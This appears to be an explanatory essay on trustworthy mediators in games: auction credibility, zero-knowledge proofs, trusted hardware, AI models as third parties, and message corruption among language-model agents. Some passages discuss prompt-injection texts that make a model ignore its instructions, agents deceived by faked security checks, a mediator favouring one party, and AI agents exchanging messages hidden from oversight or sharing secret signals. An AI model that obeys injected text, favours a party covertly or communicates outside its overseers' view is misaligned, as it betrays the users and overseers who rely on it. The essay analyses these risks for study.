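An auction's rules can sometimes make cheating unprofitable for the auctioneer. In a first-price auction with sealed bids, the winner pays her own bid, so the auctioneer has nothing to misstate, but bidders have to guess how far below their true values to bid. In an ascending auction, a bidder can stay in until the price reaches her value, and an auctioneer who invents a rival bid risks losing the real bidder, but the auction takes many rounds. A second-price auction with sealed bids takes one round and makes honest bidding optimal, but the auctioneer can overstate the second-highest bid.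 Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction can take only one round, make honest bidding optimal and leave the auctioneer no profitable way to cheat. Their proof assumes that only winners pay and that bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution.

The conflict arises because an auctioneer who collects every bid at once knows exactly how much she can cheat without being caught. The canonical mediator is in the same position, since it learns every player's type before it acts. So would be an AI system that reads all the players' files before advising them. A mediator that asks fewer questions, and asks them in sequence, has less information to exploit.

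Credibility is harder to achieve if the auctioneer has secrets too. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, find that even the optimal first-price auction is then not credible, although the ascending auction still is. They also find that the ascending auction withstands secret deals between the auctioneer and one bidder, but a first-price auction may not, even with public announcements.

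According to *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), the US Justice Department in effect argued in its 2023 suit against Google that the company used its position as auctioneer to manipulate advertising auctions. The paper builds on a cryptographic remedy in which bidders first commit to their bids and then reveal them. This prevents the auctioneer from inventing a bid after reading the others, but she can still plant fake bids beforehand and refuse to reveal those that turn out too high. The original version is therefore credible only if extremely high valuations are rare enough. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that later work extended the remedy to some auctions with several winners, but also proved that it fails for more complicated ones.

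### Proving that a hidden rule is sound

Goethe once left a secret minimum price for a new poem with his lawyer, to learn what his publisher would pay. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) uses the story to introduce a way of committing to a rule without showing it to anyone.

They apply the method to correlated equilibrium as follows:

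1. The principal, who designs the rule, publishes a cryptographic commitment to a table that turns random bits into recommended actions.
2. She adds a zero-knowledge proof that the resulting advice satisfies every obedience inequality.
3. A source that she doesn't control draws the random bits.
4. She privately tells each player what to do and proves that the recommendation came from the committed table and those bits.

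If a mediator had to prove that its rule satisfies the inequalities that make players willing to obey, it could not draw (C, C) half the time in Chicken, because one inequality would then require 1/4 to be at least 1/2. The drivers don't need to know the actual odds. The inequalities are linear, so if every rule a driver considers possible satisfies them, her average over those rules does too, and she is willing to obey.

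Obedience alone is a weak guarantee, because a rule that always picks (D, C) also satisfies the inequalities. Bob should also demand a proof that (D, C) and (C, D) are equally likely. Canetti and colleagues' method works for this and any other property that the principal can state formally and prove, but somebody has to think of the property first. The proof also assumes that the payoffs in the inequalities are correct.

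The principal still knows both recommendations and could leak them, as Goethe's lawyer did. If the players have private information, the principal can run the rule through secure computation so that she doesn't see their reports either. Canetti and colleagues warn that secure computation gives players new moves during the protocol, makes the protocol vulnerable to large coalitions and takes much more computing. Without secure computation, players only report their types, as they would to an ordinary mediator.

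### Sealing the mediator in hardware

Another way to stop a mediator from leaking information is to run it where nobody can read its memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program's data encrypted and out of reach of the computer's owner. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how outsiders can check what is running there. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it, along with a fresh random number from the person checking, so that nobody can reuse an old signature.

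*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses this hardware to solve an old problem for inventors. An investor won't pay for an idea she hasn't seen, but once she has seen it, she can use it without paying. In the paper's scheme, each side sends an AI agent into the protected environment, and the inventor's agent reveals everything. If the agents agree on a price, the environment releases the idea and the payment. Otherwise it deletes the whole conversation.

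Suppose an idea is worth 0.8 with the investor's help and 0.4 without it. If the inventor fears theft, he keeps the idea to himself, so he gets 0.4 and the investor gets nothing. Inside the environment, the agents split the gain of 0.4 equally, so the investor pays 0.6 and keeps 0.2. The agents don't have to be perfect, because the investor can cap her agent's budget and the inventor's agent can refuse a low offer.

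The hardware does have to be secure enough for the value of the secret. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among environments from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Let p be the probability of detecting any one provider's breach, C the penalty, and q = (1 − p)ᵏ the probability that all k breaches go unnoticed. The secret is safe if it is worth no more than

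k · C · (1 − q)/q.

If p is 0.1, one provider can protect a secret worth 0.11C, three can protect 1.1C and five can protect 3.5C. The paper derives this from an inequality that uses pᵏ, the probability of detecting every breach. Taken literally, that inequality would mean that each extra provider makes the secret less safe. The calculation also assumes that the providers' weaknesses are independent. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may bypass the protection through side channels, such as timing or physical access to the machine.

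Protection helps only if the players believe in it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play the inventor's agent and scored how much of the invention each disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described the environment as unprotected and 0.45 when it described it as protected. When the agent could also run a check, the average rose only to 0.47 if the check passed but dropped to 0.09 if it failed.

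Results varied widely between models. After a passed check, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less, with GPT-4o's score falling by 0.53. An unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by almost half, which is more worrying for a mediator's users. The claim was false, because Bottazzi and Park ran the test on ordinary machines and made up the check results. A dishonest operator could use the same deception on any agent that can't verify a signature itself.

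### A language model as the third party

Cryptographic protocols and simple programs need precise inputs, which most disputes don't provide. The strongest argument for an AI mediator is that it can read contracts, complaints and medical notes from many parties and work out what matters. Its users can also test copies of it in advance and erase its memory afterwards, which they can't do with a human mediator.

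Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that a capable model could act as a trusted third party if it has three properties. It must retain nothing between uses. Its users must be able to control and verify what information goes in and comes out. It must also be able to do the task and behave as the users expect. They say all three were only partly achievable at the time. For example, with the graphics processors then in use, making sure nothing remained in memory could require switching the machine off and on again.

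A simple example is two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, a limit on the size of the numbers, and two permitted answers, "first" and "second". Each answer then reveals only one bit. But if one millionaire can keep asking with a different number each time, she can work out the other's 32-bit number with 32 well-chosen questions. A model with no memory of earlier questions can't count them, so something outside the model has to keep count.

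Hardware doesn't prevent the model from revealing a secret in its answers. Duddu and He try to keep particular facts, such as a name or an address, out of the output. They train a model to resist questions designed to extract sensitive details, then have a second component check each answer and reword it if necessary. They report negligible leakage and a drop in performance of less than six percentage points on other tasks, but their analysis excludes side channels.

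A mediator in a game has to keep more than sensitive facts secret. If Alice asks why she should chicken out and the model answers that Bob might chicken out too, she may now prefer to dare, even though the model revealed no sensitive fact. An AI mediator would have to be as terse as the canonical mediator, even if its users expect reasons.

Letting players write in plain language also makes it harder to keep them honest. In Gerardi and Myerson's game, Bob can report only X or Y, so we can check whether he has a reason to lie by comparing the truth with a single lie. If he can send any text, telling the truth must serve him at least as well as sending any other text, including one written to make the model ignore its instructions. Shumailov and colleagues note that publishing a model's weights lets attackers take their time developing such texts, while keeping the weights secret makes it hard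 for users to verify what is running.

The chip's signature proves which model is running, but it doesn't show how that model will treat an input nobody has tried. A model could favour one party for reasons that neither its users nor its developer intended. One way to limit the damage is to have the model only translate each player's text into a type, and let a short published program calculate the odds and make the draw. The model could still distort the types, but it couldn't change the rule the program applies to them. This would make an AI mediator more like those in *CoopEval*, where mediation worked well among language models but ordinary software carried out the rules.

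### Getting the payoffs right

The best draw in Chicken can fail if the mediator is even slightly wrong about the payoffs, because a driver who hears C is indifferent between obeying and daring. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, a driver still obeys C as long as the payoff from daring alone is at most (4 × 0.30 + 0.35)/0.30, or about 5.17 instead of 5. A mediator that is unsure of the payoffs can therefore choose a slightly worse draw that drivers will still obey if its estimates are a little off.

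It can also ask the players, but then they may lie to influence the advice that others receive. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, found a solution for games with many players in which nobody's action has much effect on anyone else's payoff. It uses differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. In their variant, if a player changes her report from r to r′, then for every set S of possible advice to the other players,

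Pr(others' advice is in S | r) ≤ e^ε · Pr(others' advice is in S | r′) + δ,

where ε and δ are small. If ε is 0.1 and δ is practically zero, no lie can raise the probability of any particular advice to the others by more than about 10.5%. The advice to the player herself can still depend fully on her report. This matters for a route planner, for example, which has to know where she is going but shouldn't let her clear the road by lying about it.

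Kearns and colleagues show that a mediator of this kind can compute an approximate correlated equilibrium, and that reporting honestly and following its advice is then approximately optimal for every player. Players who pool their advice can't learn much about an outsider's type, although the mediator still sees every report. The method doesn't suit a game of Chicken, where each driver's choice greatly affects the other.

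### Messages that go astray

Even a perfect mediator depends on the communication channels around it. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in repeated stag hunts, with each group made up of copies of one model. In the main version, five agents announced their choices in turn. Hare always gave a payoff of 2, while stag gave 4 if at least three agents chose it and 0 otherwise. The software secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the transcript the others read and in the actions that determined payoffs.

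| Agents with reversed choices | Success judged by original choices | Success after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| **1 of 5** | 97% | 97% |
| **4 of 5** | 78% | 12% |

The agents became somewhat less willing to hunt stag, but most of the collapse came directly from the reversals. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one agent hunts stag. With four reversals, the agents whose choices were not reversed earned 1.44 on average, less than the 2 guaranteed by choosing hare. They would have earned 3.03 if the software had kept everyone's original choices.

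Liu and colleagues always corrupted messages and actions together, so they couldn't measure how much harm false messages would do alone. They also had no uncorrupted five-agent groups for comparison, and no mediator. Still, the arithmetic applies to mediated games. Digital signatures could stop anyone from altering a recommendation on its way to an agent, but they wouldn't help if something then changed the agent's action.

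Players may also have communication channels that the mediator doesn't know about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages on a large scale. Agents that can do this can also compare the advice the mediator gives them.

### Who controls the mediator

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that AI agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time. This weakens the case for replacing the mediator with a protocol that the agents run themselves. Seven players can do this if at most one is a colluder and one is faulty, but seven copies of one model may all share the same fault. A mediator may also be less neutral if its developer supplies Alice's agent but not Bob's. The mediator may have a stake in the outcome, and it and Alice's agent may respond to signals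 that Bob's agent doesn't recognise.

Hammond and colleagues also point out that binding commitments can support threats as well as cooperation, and can lock agents into mistakes. This applies especially to mediators that act for players, because their punishments take effect automatically.

A mediator that many people rely on gives its owner considerable power, even if it never breaks a rule. In Chicken, the choice between always recommending (D, C) and always recommending (C, D) decides whether Alice gets 5 or 1. The owner of a widely used mediator would make many such choices and would also receive everyone's reports. Splitting the work among several operators would reduce this power, but only if they were actually independent of one another.

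None of these safeguards protects outsiders, such as tenants whose landlords share pricing software. A mediator that is incorruptible, discreet and right about its users' payoffs is also a better tool for a cartel. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the designer of a secret rule could prove to regulators that the rule complies with the law without revealing anything else about it. A pricing company, for example, might prove that its recommendations use no competitor's private data. But such a proof covers only what the regulator can state formally, and Canetti and colleagues accept that checking whether a rule follows the spirit of a law may require reading the rule.
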